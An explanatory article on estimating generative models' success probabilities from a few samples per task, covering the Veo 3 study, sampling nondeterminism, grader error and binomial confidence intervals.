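# Estimating what a generative model can do from a few samples per task

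## What a success rate over a few samples measures

A generative model can give different outputs for the same request, so one run may solve a problem that the next gets wrong. Evaluators therefore run a model several times on each task and report the share of runs that succeed. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's survey of the video model Veo 3, which Google released in July 2025, applies this method to 62 kinds of task. For each, the researchers supplied a starting image and a written instruction, generated twelve videos (744 in all), and judged for themselves which ones solved the task. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred picture in all twelve videos, drew a square in four (a rate of 0.33), and steered a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese in two (0.17). The paper presents these rates as a "rough estimate" of performance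 and keeps them separate from a larger set of measurements on seven tasks.

They also say that a rate above 0 suggests the model can solve the task, and that a rate near 1 indicates it does so reliably, whatever the random seed (the number that sets the randomness in a run). Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, studied the same model with six videos per prompt and similarly treated a higher rate as a sign of a more stable capability. Yet the first team concluded that video models can already reason about tasks for which they had no specific training, and the second that they are "not yet reliable" at it. These conclusions need not conflict, because the teams used different tasks. They may also differ partly because each team emphasizes a different reading of the rates. Either reading requires inferring a lasting property of the model from six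 or twelve videos, an inference tested below.

### Why the same request gives different outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the likeliest token and so produce the same answer every time, though *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this with "at least theoretically". Hardware is one reason answers can still differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities vary between runs on the same processor, sometimes enough to swap the order of two candidates. A single different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

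Video models get most of their variety from starting noise. The *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from compressed video and audio. To make a new clip, such a model starts with random noise and removes it in steps. *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?* (2026) notes that different starting noise can lead to large differences in content and motion under the same prompt. A user can keep the noise the same by fixing the seed. Google Cloud, in its *VideoGenerationModelParams* reference page, promises consistent results for the same seed and inputs only when automatic prompt enhancement is off. It is on by default. Wiedemer and colleagues used Veo 3 through an interface in which a language model rewrites the prompt first, and they treated the rewriter and video generator as one system. Their twelve videos may therefore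 differ in the wording that reached the generator as well as in the noise.

Repeated runs of the same task can diverge even more for agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps, because an early action changes what the agent has to work with afterwards. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) lists ambiguous requests and the behaviour of the surrounding software among the causes of this divergence.

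The variation between samples is large enough to change whether a prompt counts as a success or a failure. In *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) gave the video model Mochi prompts that exclude something, such as a highway at sunset with no vehicles. When the first clip failed, regenerating it with only the seed changed produced a success 25% of the time. An evaluator who generated one clip per prompt would have recorded all of those prompts as failures.

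### Task, sample, grader and success probability

A *task* here means one fixed input together with the rule for judging the outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it in much the same way. The rule is included because changing it can greatly change the result. In twelve Veo 3 videos, a person has to get a walnut out of an aquarium. Eleven succeed if any retrieval with a tool counts, but only one succeeds if the tool may not pass through the glass. The two rules make these two different tasks, even though the videos are the same. A *kind of task* is a class of similar tasks. For example, maze solving is a kind of task, and the picture with the mouse and the cheese, together with its rule, is one task of that kind.

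A *sample* is one output or, for an agent, one complete attempt. (Anthropic calls this a trial.) The *grader* is the person, program or model that marks each sample as a success or failure.

Each task then has a *success probability*, p, which is the chance that a fresh sample succeeds. Write x for the task, y for a possible output, π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces y when given x, and r(x, y) for the grader's decision, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

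p = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), with the sum running over all possible outputs y.

The success probability p is the total probability of all the outputs that the grader would accept. Nobody can compute it directly, since that would mean grading every answer the model could generate, as *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) observes. Evaluators instead draw n samples, count the c that succeed, and report the *observed success rate* c/n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions the observed rates average out to p.

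The value of p depends on the model, prompt, settings and grader as well as the difficulty of the task. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) assigns a separate p to each translation of a mathematics problem, because the same model may do better in one language than in another. In the Veo 3 study, rewording the instruction changed success rates a great deal.

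The observed rate is also coarser than p. The multilingual study draws five samples per problem, so its rates can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, while p can be anything from 0 to 1. With twelve samples, the smallest rate above zero is one in twelve, or about 0.08. Five very different Veo 3 tasks have this rate, including colourising a photograph and popping numbered bubbles in order, but their true success probabilities could easily differ severalfold.

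### The coin-flip model

To estimate p from c, statisticians treat each sample as the flip of a weighted coin that lands heads with probability p. This assumes that p stays the same from sample to sample and that the samples are independent, meaning that once p is known, one outcome doesn't help predict the next. Using a fresh random seed each time and keeping the set-up unchanged normally satisfies both assumptions. They can fail, for instance, when a provider updates the model halfway through or when one attempt by an agent leaves files behind for the next.

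If they hold, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution:

P(c successes in n samples) = (n choose c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c).

The last two factors give the probability of any one particular sequence with c successes and n − c failures. The first factor counts how many such sequences there are. Take p = 0.5 and n = 12, a model that solves the task exactly half the time and an evaluator who makes twelve videos. All 4,096 sequences of success and failure are then equally likely, and 924 of them contain six successes, so the chance of observing a rate of exactly 0.5 is 22.6%. The rest of the distribution looks like this:

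| Successes out of 12 | Observed rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.00 to 0.17 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 12.1% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 19.3% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 22.6% |
| 7 | 0.58 | 19.3% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 12.1% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 5.4% |
| 10 to 12 | 0.83 to 1.00 | 1.9% |

So the observed rate differs from the true value more than three times in four. The difference is usually small, but about 15% of the time the observed rate is 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher. If two teams test the same model on the same task, each with twelve videos of its own, they will get the same count only 16% of the time. In about 31% of cases, chance alone will make their counts differ by three or more, a gap of at least 0.25 between the published rates.

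If Veo 3 had p = 0.5 on every one of the 62 tasks, about nine of them would still show a rate of 0.25 or below, or 0.75 or above, and a reader of the chart could mistake this for a profile of strengths and weaknesses. The real rates vary much more. Thirteen of them are 1.0, which a model with p = 0.5 on every task would almost never reach on even one of them, so the tasks do differ in how well Veo 3 handles them. But turning a selfie into a professional headshot scored 0.42 and driving a robot to a blue area scored 0.58, a difference of two videos, which is too small to justify ranking one task above the other.

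The number of successes varies most when p = 0.5. Its standard deviation, √(np(1 − p)), is 1.7 here and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1.

### Which question the rate is supposed to answer

The relevant success rate depends on how the model will be used. Someone who will run it once needs p itself, which evaluators call pass@1. A designer who plans to generate ten clips and keep one needs pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A company whose agent handles refunds needs pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, because each attempt involves a different customer's money. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Under the same assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is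 above 98%, so the same agent would look nearly perfect in one product and unusable in another.

Saying that Veo 3 "has the ability" to do a task is close to claiming that some attempt will work if one makes enough of them, while saying that it "solves it reliably" is close to claiming that all attempts will. The success rate over twelve videos most directly estimates a quantity between these two, the chance that a single attempt works.

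Success in any of several attempts is also less useful if no one can tell which attempt succeeded. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) found that error on a colour-transformation task fell steadily as the newer video models Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 made more attempts. They picked the best attempt by comparing each one with the correct answer, and they call the result an upper bound, since a user does not have that answer. Milletarì and Kundu add that retries can be a poor remedy for agents on long tasks, where every attempt takes substantial time and computing power.

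### These tasks, or tasks like them

A success rate also may not apply to tasks that weren't tested. The 0.17 for maze solving comes from one maze. Another ten thousand videos of the mouse and the cheese would determine p for that picture almost exactly, but a reader would learn almost nothing about how Veo 3 does on other mazes. For the quantitative part of their study, Wiedemer and colleagues generated 50 random mazes of each size. The same problem applies to a whole benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to establish because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions,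 NIST found pairs of language models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

More samples per task reduce the uncertainty about the benchmark as far as the budget allows, but they give no information about untried tasks and cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks. The Veo 3 survey lists its failure cases, such as tying a knot and folding laundry, separately and without rates, and the lowest rate among the 62 tasks is one success in twelve. Every published rate is above zero partly because of this sorting, so the rates do not show that Veo 3 has some ability at nearly everything.

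### Where a few samples are all there is

Some evaluators can avoid most of the noise by drawing many more samples. For *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), researchers drew at least 16,384 answers to each mathematics problem from each model to measure success probabilities far below one in a thousand. This is feasible, though still costly, because the answers are short text. It isn't feasible for video, which Wiedemer and colleagues called expensive to generate in 2025 and Hochlehnert and colleagues still called expensive in November 2026. Long agent runs pose the same problem. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports on fifteen tasks with five attempts at each, for every model in each of three conditions, and presents its error ranges as describing only those fifteen tasks. Human grading also limits the number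 of samples, even when outputs are inexpensive to generate. Someone had to watch all 744 of the Veo 3 videos, and Anthropic describes human graders as the gold standard for quality but slow and expensive.

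## Producing and grading the samples

The success probability p depends on the whole set-up, so an evaluator needs to settle the set-up before sampling and keep it the same throughout. The set-up includes the prompt, the temperature, the limits on time and output length, the tools the model may use, any software that rewrites the prompt before it reaches the model, and the rule for what counts as one attempt. Some of these choices can change p from near zero to near one.

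### Prompts

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the effect of wording with a symmetry puzzle. Veo 3 received a picture of a grid with a coloured pattern on its left half and had to fill in the mirror image on the right, with every cell correct. One set of 25 pictures showed shapes such as letters and hearts, and another set of 25 showed random patterns. Ten wordings of the same request produced success rates from 8% to 48% on the shapes and from 4% to 68% on the random patterns, which are gaps of 40 and 64 percentage points. Here are six of the ten, in paraphrase:

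| Wording | Shapes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly reflect the pattern and leave the existing half alone | 48% | 68% |
| The same, plus a static camera | 42% | 65% |
| The same, plus a static camera and a reminder that the result must be symmetrical | 36% | 52% |
| Reflect the pattern | 28% | 40% |
| Complete the pattern in a smooth, realistic animation | 12% | 4% |
| Timelapse of a pixel artist drawing a symmetrical pattern | 8% | 20% |

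Part of this spread is luck, because the gap between the highest and lowest of ten noisy rates exaggerates the true difference. If all ten wordings had the same true rate on the shapes, about 27%, the best and worst would still differ by more than 25 points on average with 25 videos each, and by 40 or more about 6% of the time. But luck can't explain the gap of 64 points, and the same three wordings did best on both sets of pictures, so wording does affect the rate. The small differences among those three could easily be noise, so they don't show that asking for a static camera lowers the rate.

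Prompt details that look irrelevant can also affect the results. When Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to mark out the objects in a photograph, it did better when the prompt specified a green background than a white one (overlap scores of 0.74 and 0.66). They suspect this is because green-screen footage is so common.

They describe their results as best-effort estimates from carefully chosen prompts, and argue that performance under any one prompt is a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better prompt may exist. This is a fair claim about the true success rate p, but an observed rate can exceed p by luck, and picking the highest-scoring of ten wordings makes that more likely. The solution is to choose the wording on one set of tasks and measure the success rate on another.

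Wiedemer and colleagues also think that the language model that rewrites Veo 3's prompts probably solved some of the tasks, including a small Sudoku that was solved correctly in eight of twelve videos. That rate is still a sound estimate for someone who uses the whole service, but it is poor evidence about the video model. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that a language model alone could not reliably find the answer from the picture.

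### Frames and attempts

Veo 3's clips last eight seconds at 24 frames a second, so each contains 192 candidate answers. The model tends to keep animating a scene after it has finished the task, so it may solve a puzzle halfway through and then spoil it. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore scored several tasks in two ways. The *best frame* score uses whichever frame comes closest to the correct answer. They treat it as a ceiling, because nobody knows in advance which frame that will be. The *last frame* score uses the final frame, which a user can pick without knowing the answer, though it may understate what the model achieved earlier in the clip. The symmetry rates above are best-frame rates, so a user who took the last frame of each clip could do no better and would probably do worse.

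A good prompt can narrow the gap. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest asking for a visible signal, such as a glowing red dot, when the model reaches the goal, and giving the model something harmless to animate. In one task they had a spinning colour wheel appear in a corner after the answer, which helped the rest of the picture stay still.

An attempt can also combine several outputs. In a test of visual analogies, Wiedemer and colleagues made ten Veo 3 videos per puzzle and took the majority answer. On puzzles about reflecting or rotating an object, accuracy fell as they added votes because the model kept using the wrong axis, so a vote among ten videos has a lower p than a single video does. For agents, the evaluator has to say whether one attempt may include restarts, helper agents or a chance to test the answer before submitting it.

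### Limits, effort and tools

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) shows how much the limit on answer length can change a score. Verma ran the language model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, and changed only the maximum number of tokens per answer. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, and 93.18% with 1,024. At 256 tokens, 59% of its answers reached the limit, so that score mostly reflects the limit. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 changed seven answers and corrected none. Verma advises evaluators to raise the limit on a separate set of tasks until almost no answers reach it, and to publish the share that still do.

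For agents, the corresponding limits are hours and computing effort. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 56 research tasks in physics, with three attempts at each and up to ten hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2% of its attempts at its highest effort setting and 19.6% at a lower one, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7.1% and 4.2%. These differences amount to six and five attempts out of 168, too few to settle how much the extra effort helps. Still, scores are hard to compare without their effort settings and tools. *FrontierPhysics* ran most models in an agent program from the model's own developer and seven others in Anthropic's Claude Code, so each score reflects both the model and the program.

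### When twelve samples are worth fewer than twelve

The coin-flip model requires independent samples with the same p, and ordinary accidents can break either condition. Reusing a random seed can produce the same output twice, so twelve videos made from six seeds may be no more informative than six. Caching can also cause duplicates if the service answers a repeated request with an old answer. In *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) drew 16 programs per task from small language models and gave each sample its own seed to guard against repeats.

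Files that an agent leaves behind can make the next attempt easier, if they contain part of the solution, or harder, if they fill the disk. The standard precaution is to run every attempt in a fresh sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

Even weak dependence is costly. If every pair of samples on a task has correlation ρ, the variance of the observed rate is

[p(1 − p)/n] · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

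For n = 12 and ρ = 0.1, the second factor is 2.1, so the twelve samples are worth fewer than six independent ones.

A model update midway through sampling causes a different problem. Suppose the provider replaces a model that has p = 0.2 with one that has p = 0.8 after the sixth of twelve samples. The observed rate will average 0.5, which is wrong for both versions, and the count won't look odd. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and it supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes. Evaluators can record this fingerprint with each sample. Tasks can also change midway. You et al. corrected some of their tasks after a first round, then re-ran or regraded the attempts that the corrections could have affected.

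### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repeated sampling, because answers can still differ from run to run. Work from 2025 and 2026 explains why they differ.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits of a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, which add up to slightly different totals in different orders. Such a difference can change which of two almost tied tokens ranks first. In one of the paper's runs, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. In another run on the same question, "know" was ahead, and the two answers differed from that word on.

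Rounding alone can't fully explain the varying results, because the same additions in the same order always give the same result. The order changes because a server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the same prompt can therefore yield different tokens alone and in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation may be repeatable for any given batch and still depend on which batch a request joins. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies varying load, and thus varying batch size, as "the primary reason" that nearly all language model services give inconsistent answers.

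The effect of hardware and batch size on scores ranges from negligible to large. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero with twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation.

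Verma found that turning on prefix caching, which reuses the computation for an opening that several prompts share, changed the text of answers far more than the score. Depending on the model, between 34% and 47% of answers to GSM8K problems changed, but mean accuracy moved by less than one point for all three models he tested. Between 1% and 2% of the problems went from right to wrong, and a similar number went from wrong to right. An average over hundreds of short problems is therefore unlikely to change much, but the result on a single task, or on thirty tasks with very long answers, could.

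Temperature zero is also poorly suited to repeated sampling. When Verma re-ran Qwen3-8B without changing the software, fewer than 1% of its answers changed. Twelve samples from one server under unchanged conditions may therefore be twelve copies of one answer, and their agreement is no evidence about what another server would produce. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs of random sampling at a temperature above zero when resources allow. When resources allow only one run at temperature zero, they recommend 32-bit arithmetic.

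### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier. Its example is a set of true-or-false questions that a model answers with a single token. At temperature 1, the model's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every success probability above 0.5 becomes 1 and every one below 0.5 becomes 0.

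Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero therefore reduces the within-task variance, which is the average of p(1 − p) and comes from random sampling on each question, from 1/6 to 0. It also raises the between-task variance, which measures how much the true success probabilities differ from question to question, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one sample per question, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4 at temperature 1 and still 1/4 at temperature zero, so lowering the temperature does not reduce it.

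At temperature 1, an evaluator can reduce the within-task variance by drawing more samples, and twelve per question bring the total variance down to 1/12 + 1/72, or about 0.10. At temperature zero, the total stays at 0.25 however many samples the evaluator draws. This matters whenever the questions represent a wider population, because the between-task variance then limits how precisely the benchmark's average can estimate the average for that population.

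In a second example, Miller spreads the success probabilities evenly from 1/3 to 1. Lowering the temperature to zero then raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4 and makes the between-task variance five times as large, although the model's parameters are the same. Both examples rely on one-token answers. In a long answer, taking the likeliest token at every step can produce an answer the model would rarely give otherwise, so the effect of temperature zero is harder to predict than simple rounding. Because p at temperature zero is a different quantity from p at temperature 1, the one worth measuring is the one that users will experience.

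### Samples that crash, time out or come back empty

Some attempts produce nothing to grade, for example because they time out. Suppose twelve attempts produce six successes, three failures and three timeouts. Counting the timeouts as failures gives a success rate of 0.50, and leaving them out gives 0.67. The second rate measures only how often the model succeeds when it finishes. Models tend to run out of time on the tasks that are hardest for them, so leaving out timeouts inflates their success rates most on those tasks.

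You and colleagues handle interrupted attempts according to what interrupted them. If an agent uses up its ten hours or exhausts the computer's memory, the attempt counts as a failure. If the sandbox disappears or the provider's service breaks down, they run the attempt again. Any attempt still missing at the end also counts as a failure. They report five of these out of 4,368, four of them from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That model passed 6 of 168 attempts, or 3.6%, and would have reached 6.0% if all four missing attempts had succeeded. Readers can work out this range because the number of missing attempts is published.

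Grau García and colleagues follow a similar rule for bad outputs. Empty, truncated, malformed and crashing programs all score zero, and the denominator is always 16. They are stricter about missing or duplicate records, which block publication of the result until someone resolves them. Both rules are defensible if the evaluator adopts them before seeing the scores. However, re-running an attempt until one finishes can favour short attempts, because long ones have more time in which to lose their sandbox.

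### Grader error

A grader can reject a good sample (a miss) or accept a bad one (a false success). If the miss rate is m and the false-success rate is f, the observed success rate will on average be

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

The first term is the share of samples that succeed and pass, and the second is the share that fail but pass anyway. With p = 0.5, m = 10% and f = 2%, their sum is 0.46. Drawing more samples only brings the observed rate closer to 0.46. An evaluator who knows both error rates can recover p by subtracting f from the long-run observed rate and dividing by 1 − m − f.

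When real successes are rare, the second term dominates. If a model never solves a task and the grader has a false-success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one apparent success in twelve samples is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. In a survey of 62 such tasks, about 13 would show a success rate above zero, and anyone who took that as a sign of ability would wrongly conclude that the model can solve them.

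The 2% figure is only an illustration, and the Veo 3 researchers, who judged the survey videos themselves, may have graded more accurately. But five of their tasks have exactly one success in twelve, so each of those five claims of ability depends on the judgement of a single video. Missed successes also weaken claims of reliability. If a model always solves a task and the grader misses 5% of successes, the chance of recording twelve out of twelve is only 54%.

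Some grading rules let a model pass by chance. In the visual analogy test, a language model decided which of three candidate objects Veo 3's answer most resembled. If the video showed no object, or one of the wrong type, the researchers picked a candidate at random, so such a video passed a third of the time. In another test, Veo 3 had to extract between one and nine animals from a picture, and the score depended only on getting the number right. A random guess is right one time in nine, but the chance of at least one right guess in ten attempts is 69%. Wiedemer and colleagues report this chance level. Veo 3 reached 93%, while Veo 2 scored close to chance. Without the chance level for comparison, Veo 2 would have looked fairly good at counting.

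### Measured error rates, and how to reduce them

In the benchmark by You and colleagues, a program tests the agent's numerical results, and an AI reviewer then judges the research against criteria written by the physicist who set the task. Physicists checked this grading unusually thoroughly. They went through all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at the lower effort setting and found nine that had been wrongly marked as failures. Correcting these raised the pass rate from 14.9% (25 attempts) to 20.2% (34 attempts).

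The miss rate in the formula is the share of real successes that the grader rejected, which is 9 out of 34, or 26%, rather than 9 out of 168, or 5%. Eight of the nine errors came from flaws in the tasks, such as unclear instructions and overly strict tolerances. The other was the reviewer's mistake.

The grading errors also clustered. All three attempts at a task about optical-tweezer holography were wrongly marked as failures, so the task scored zero out of three even though the model had solved it every time. Clustering also affects the 62-task example. If a grader's false successes concentrate on a few tasks with a misleading kind of wrong answer, fewer than 13 tasks will show a false success, but each of those may show several.

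Different automatic graders can give different scores to the same outputs. Verma applied three rules for finding the final number to one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K, and the scores were 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. The rule that gave the lowest score sometimes took a number from the middle of the working. For the visual analogies, Wiedemer and colleagues compared their automatic grader with their own judgements on 25 samples of each type and found agreement above 88%. That is high enough to distinguish a rate of 0.9 from one of 0.3, but an error rate near 12% would be too high to measure a true rate of 0.05 reliably.

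You and colleagues also had a second AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol had already graded. The two gave GPT-6 Astra almost the same number of passes, 26 and 25. Of 166 attempts by Opus 5.5 itself, Opus passed 44 and Sol passed 37. You and colleagues conclude that Opus is more lenient towards its own model family. That is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out that Sol is too harsh on a rival developer's model. Human experts would have to check the disputed attempts to tell which explanation is right.

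Double grading works best against false successes. If two graders make independent mistakes, each with a false-success rate of 2%, and a sample passes only when both accept it, the combined rate is 0.04%. Among 62 unsolvable tasks, the expected number with an apparent success then falls from 13 to about 0.3. Misses increase because either grader can now reject a good sample. If each misses 5% of good samples, together they miss nearly 10%. Sending disagreements to a third grader avoids many of these misses. Adding graders doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes, which is a real risk when they are language models working from the same flawed instructions.

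Re-examining only the apparent successes takes less work. If one of a task's twelve videos passed, the evaluator rewatches only that video, which is enough to check a claim that the model can do the task at all. It isn't enough for estimating a success rate, because it removes false successes but doesn't find successes that were wrongly graded as failures. All nine errors that the physicists found were among GPT-6 Astra's 143 recorded failures, so estimating the rate accurately also requires inspecting a random sample of the failures.

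## Estimating the success rate on one task

The observed rate c/n does not show how far it may be from p. Statisticians therefore add a *95% confidence interval*, a range computed by a method designed to contain p in about 95% of repetitions. The share of repetitions in which the range actually contains p is the method's *coverage*. Coverage depends on n and p, and it can be much lower than the intended 95%.

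All the intervals below assume the coin-flip model and correct grades. A grader's false successes would shift every one of them.

### Why the textbook interval fails

The interval in most introductory textbooks, also called the Wald interval, is

c/n ± 1.96 · √[(c/n)(1 − c/n)/n].

The square root is the estimated *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed rate and p. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Six successes in twelve give a range of 22% to 78%, which is reasonable. With no successes, or with nothing but successes, the expression under the root is zero and the interval has no width. Three failures in three clips would give a range of 0% to 0%, which would mean that the model can never do the task. One success in twelve gives −7% to 24%, which includes impossible values.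 Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found both faults in error bars they computed for language models on a 20-question test of tool use.

The textbook interval also does badly in the middle of the range. With p = 0.5 and n = 12, it contains 0.5 only when the count is between 4 and 8. Three successes, for example, give an interval that ends at 0.495. The count falls outside 4 to 8 with probability 14.6%, so coverage is 85.4%.

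Taking a few more samples may not improve the coverage of the standard 95% interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that its coverage at p = 0.5 is 95.1% with 17 samples, 90.4% with 18, and 91.9% with 40. Coverage jumps because successes come in whole numbers, so a small change in n can make the interval for one likely count miss the true value. Many textbooks recommend checking that np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, but the case with 40 samples passes easily, and the check requires knowing p.

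### Three better intervals

**Wilson.** The textbook formula computes the standard error from the observed rate, which is why it collapses at 0 and 1. The Wilson interval instead tries every candidate value of p, computes the standard error that this value would imply, and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of c/n. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96 and r = c/n, gives

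(c + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] · √[r(1 − r) + z²/(4n)].

With no successes in n samples, the interval runs from 0 to 3.84/(n + 3.84). The method still approximates the binomial distribution with a normal one.

**Clopper–Pearson.** This interval uses the binomial distribution itself. Its lower limit is the value of p at which c or more successes would have a chance of exactly 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which c or fewer would have a chance of 2.5%. Software finds both from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

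lower limit = B(0.025; c, n − c + 1), upper limit = B(0.975; c + 1, n − c),

where B(q; a, b) is the point below which a Beta(a, b) distribution has a share q of its probability. The lower limit is 0 when c = 0, and the upper limit is 1 when c = n. If the coin-flip model holds, coverage is at least 95% for every p and every n.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p is before sampling. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the plausibility of each p is proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1). Multiplying this by the probability of the data, p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c), gives another beta distribution, Beta(c + a, n − c + b). The 95% interval runs from its 2.5% quantile, B(0.025; c + a, n − c + b), to its 97.5% quantile, B(0.975; c + a, n − c + b). This interval has a more direct meaning than a confidence interval because, given the prior and the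 data, p lies inside it with 95% probability. The *uniform prior*, Beta(1, 1), treats all values of p as equally plausible.

The table gives all four intervals in per cent. Three and five samples have no exact half, so it uses the count just below.

| Successes | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 56 | 0 to 71 | 1 to 60 |
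| 1 of 3 | −20 to 87 | 6 to 79 | 1 to 91 | 7 to 81 |
| 3 of 3 | 100 to 100 | 44 to 100 | 29 to 100 | 40 to 99 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 43 | 0 to 52 | 0 to 46 |
| 2 of 5 | −3 to 83 | 12 to 77 | 5 to 85 | 12 to 78 |
| 5 of 5 | 100 to 100 | 57 to 100 | 48 to 100 | 54 to 100 |
| 0 of 12 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 24 | 0 to 26 | 0 to 25 |
| 6 of 12 | 22 to 78 | 25 to 75 | 21 to 79 | 25 to 75 |
| 12 of 12 | 100 to 100 | 76 to 100 | 74 to 100 | 75 to 100 |
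| 0 of 20 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 16 | 0 to 17 | 0 to 16 |
| 10 of 20 | 28 to 72 | 30 to 70 | 27 to 73 | 30 to 70 |
| 20 of 20 | 100 to 100 | 84 to 100 | 83 to 100 | 84 to 100 |

With twelve or more samples, the three better methods agree to within a few points, and the number of samples matters far more than the choice among them. All three leave the success rate very uncertain with only three samples.

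### Choosing between them

With n = 12 and p = 0.5, all three methods have 96.1% coverage, because each includes 0.5 for every success count from 3 to 9. Their coverage differs when p is near 0 or 1. If p = 0.99, the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals contain p only after a perfect score, which happens 89% of the time, while Clopper–Pearson coverage is above 99%. Wilson's coverage is lowest, at about 84%, when p is just above 0.985 or just below 0.015.

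The uniform-prior interval also always excludes the true success rate of a model that never fails. After twelve successes in twelve attempts, for example, it stops at 99.8%. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) criticizes Bayesian intervals generally for such zero coverage and prefers the Wilson interval. The usual fix is to extend the interval to 100% after a perfect score and to 0% after no successes.

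Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Textbook intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time even at size 100, while the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals came close to 95% at every size. This test favours the uniform prior, because a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction when its prior matches the distribution of true rates. When they drew the true rates from other distributions, such as one concentrated around 83%, the uniform-prior intervals were too wide in small samples, which is a fairly harmless error.

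Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% interval should contain the true success rate at least 95% of the time or about 95% of the time. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative". For 40 samples or fewer, they recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval with the *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), which gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. In a published comment, Corcoran and Mehta reply that coverage above 95% is better than coverage below it, and they favour newer intervals that guarantee at least 95% but are shorter than Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues answer that most statistical models are approximate, so a guarantee based on one is approximate too.

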